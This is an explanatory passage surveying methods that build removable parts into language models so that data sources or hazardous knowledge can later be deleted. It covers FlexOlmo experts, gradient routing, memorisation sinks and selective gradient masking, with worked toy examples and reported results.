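In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) use a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of several parallel subnetworks, called experts. Instead of training every model from scratch on a small shard, they first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. They then trained seven more experts, each on 50 billion tokens from a single source such as news, code or Reddit. They kept the public model frozen while training these experts, so each source could change only its own expert and that expert's row in the router. The combined model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active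 for any token.

To remove a source, Shi and colleagues delete its expert and router row. This leaves exactly the model they would have built without that source. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

An optional final step weakens this guarantee by tuning the whole router on public texts, including some chosen because they resemble the private data. If an expert is later deleted, the router's remaining rows will still have been tuned with it present, so exact removal would require repeating the step without that expert. The step raised the average score on 31 tasks from 51.3 to 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

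To measure how much training the parts separately hurts performance, Shi and colleagues trained a smaller version on public text and three other sources and compared it with a mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, same data | 51.5 |

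Training on the data separately does not make the model worse at equal compute, but a developer who can pool the data and train with more compute gets a better model. FlexOlmo also takes more compute to run. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much per token as an ordinary model with seven billion parameters.

FlexOlmo can only remove whole sources. To remove one news article, the owner would have to retrain the news expert, and this method can't remove anything from the public data. Private data can also leak while its expert is in use. When Shi and colleagues prompted the combined model with the openings of mathematics documents, it reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for the public model. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that FlexOlmo's router reveals the average embedding (a numerical summary) of each owner's private data, and proposes blending that average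 with public data. Deleting an expert and its router row doesn't affect copies of the model that other people already have.

*FlexMoRE* (2026) extends the design with low-rank experts, which are small additions to the public model instead of full-size subnetworks. Owners can choose different sizes for their experts.

### Routing gradients inside one network

SISA and FlexOlmo keep data apart by training separate components. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead train one network on all the data but control which parameters each example updates. Each example passes forward through the whole network as usual. During the backward pass, a mask multiplies the gradients, and a zero in the mask stops the example from changing the parameters that gradient would have updated. After training, the developer deletes the part of the network that the unwanted data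 was used to update.

The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers and routed selected tokens from these stories to the new neurons. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories.

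When every forest story was labelled, filtering out those stories before training made the model most resistant to relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, because a filtered model learns normally from every forest story the filter misses. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

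Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small region of its first eight layers. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged general ability at least as much as performance on biology. After brief fine-tuning on web text and some retraining on two biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on biology texts and 0.03 on web text. These increases are relative to the same model before the deletion, so they don't show how close it came to a model trained without virology data.

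### Why blocking the gradient isn't enough

Blocking gradients doesn't make removal exact, because the removable part still affects what the rest of the network learns. Suppose a model predicts (u + v)x, where v is the removable part. Both parameters start at 0, the step size is 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error. The unwanted example, (1, 1), updates only v, which rises to 0.5. The next example, (1, 3), updates only u. Because v's output has reduced the error from 3 to 2.5, u rises to 1.25 instead of 1.5. After v is deleted, the model predicts 1.25 at x = 1, whereas a model trained without the unwanted example would predict 1.5.

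In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) prove a version of this for simple two-layer networks. In their experiments with language models, deleting the routed neurons harmed general performance more the longer the models had trained. The models were also worse than ordinary ones before any deletion, because most of their neurons couldn't learn from the routed texts.

Their alternative, the memorisation sink, lets most neurons learn from every text. Its purpose is to remove word-for-word memory of texts that appear many times in the training data. In their small experiments, 70% of the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons were shared, and the rest formed a pool of sinks. Each text had an identifier that switched on the same 30% of the pool every time that text appeared. Between repetitions of a text, other texts tend to overwrite what the shared neurons memorised from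 it, but they disturb its sinks less often. The memorised wording therefore builds up in the sinks, and deleting them removes much of it.

Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text mixed with repeated children's stories. With ordinary training, the loss was far lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. Deleting the sink neurons closed at least half of this gap, and performance on new stories stayed close to that of ordinarily trained models. In a smaller test, the loss on the repeated stories after deletion was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them, so the shared neurons still held some of the memorised information.

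This is very different from a removal effect, because the method is designed to keep the general skills that the repeated stories taught, which would partly disappear if the developer retrained without the stories. It also isn't designed to delete one text at a time. Ghosal and colleagues deleted the whole pool, and if the identifiers choose sinks at random, deleting one text's sinks would also delete about 30% of any other text's. The method still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%.

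### Selective gradient masking and missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address the problem with v more directly. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three groups of training data differently:

- Examples labelled as unwanted pass through the whole network but update only the removable parameters.
- Examples confidently labelled as wanted pass through the network with the removable parameters set to zero.
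- All other examples train the whole network normally.

In the example with u and v, setting v to zero for (1, 3) makes the error 3, so u rises to 1.5, the right answer. If every example were correctly labeled and belonged to one of the first two groups, the kept parameters would never depend on the content of the unwanted data. But in the experiments, the third group contained most of the wanted data, so the removal was approximate.

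The third group is also where the method can outperform filtering. Suppose the labels miss a second copy of (1, 1), and v is 0.5 when the model trains on it. The prediction is then only 0.5 too low, so u and v each rise by 0.25. Deleting v leaves a prediction of 0.25. An ordinary one-parameter model trained only on the missed copy would predict 0.5. If v had already learned the right answer, u would have learned nothing from the missed copy. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

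Shilov and colleagues measured absorption on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted data. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model without its removable part predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second token count to the first leakage. It was about 0.7% here, compared with 100% by definition for filtering. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but this is a narrow range of very small models.

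This experiment also included a model that had seen no Spanish. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, selective gradient masking gave a loss on Spanish very close to that model's. The English of the model trained with masking was about as good as that of a filtered model stopped 80% of the way through training.

A more realistic test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One filter dropped biology articles, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss, so a higher figure means worse performance.

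| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Biology filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they were trained with the same compute on fewer subjects. Articles on other subjects contain some biology, so none of these models is equivalent to one trained without any.

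The 99% looks less impressive because the model's figure for biology was already 85% before the deletion, so masking had mostly stopped it from learning the subject. With looser masking, the figure was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version is more useful to a developer who wants to offer one model with biology and one without, but it removes less biology than filtering does.

The removal was hard to undo. The model needed 92 million tokens of further biology training to regain the ordinary model's performance on biology, as many as a model trained with the stricter filter and far more than the 13 million needed by a model edited after ordinary training. However, its loss fell faster at first than that of a model trained with the biology filter and matched on general knowledge, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

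### Adding removable parts to an existing model

Selective gradient masking requires training from scratch, which limits who can use it. Two papers from October 2026 start from existing models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* freezes a pretrained model and routes updates into adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. The largest models tested have eight billion parameters for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. The frozen model can't absorb any of the new data, but deleting an adapter can't remove anything the model learned earlier.

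*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model already has into a set of removable experts. Hazardous text updates only those experts and the routers. General text never uses the removable experts, so the original experts have to work without them, and the hazardous knowledge in the original experts should fade. But the attention layers and other shared parameters stay frozen, so they keep any hazardous knowledge they had. The routers also learn from both kinds of text.

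Training a model to separate its knowledge may also make later edits safer. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* applies selective gradient masking in only some training steps and finds that the model's biology knowledge then shares less structure with the knowledge to be kept. A developer could therefore use partial masking to prepare a model for ordinary unlearning, without relying on deleting one region to remove all of that biology knowledge.
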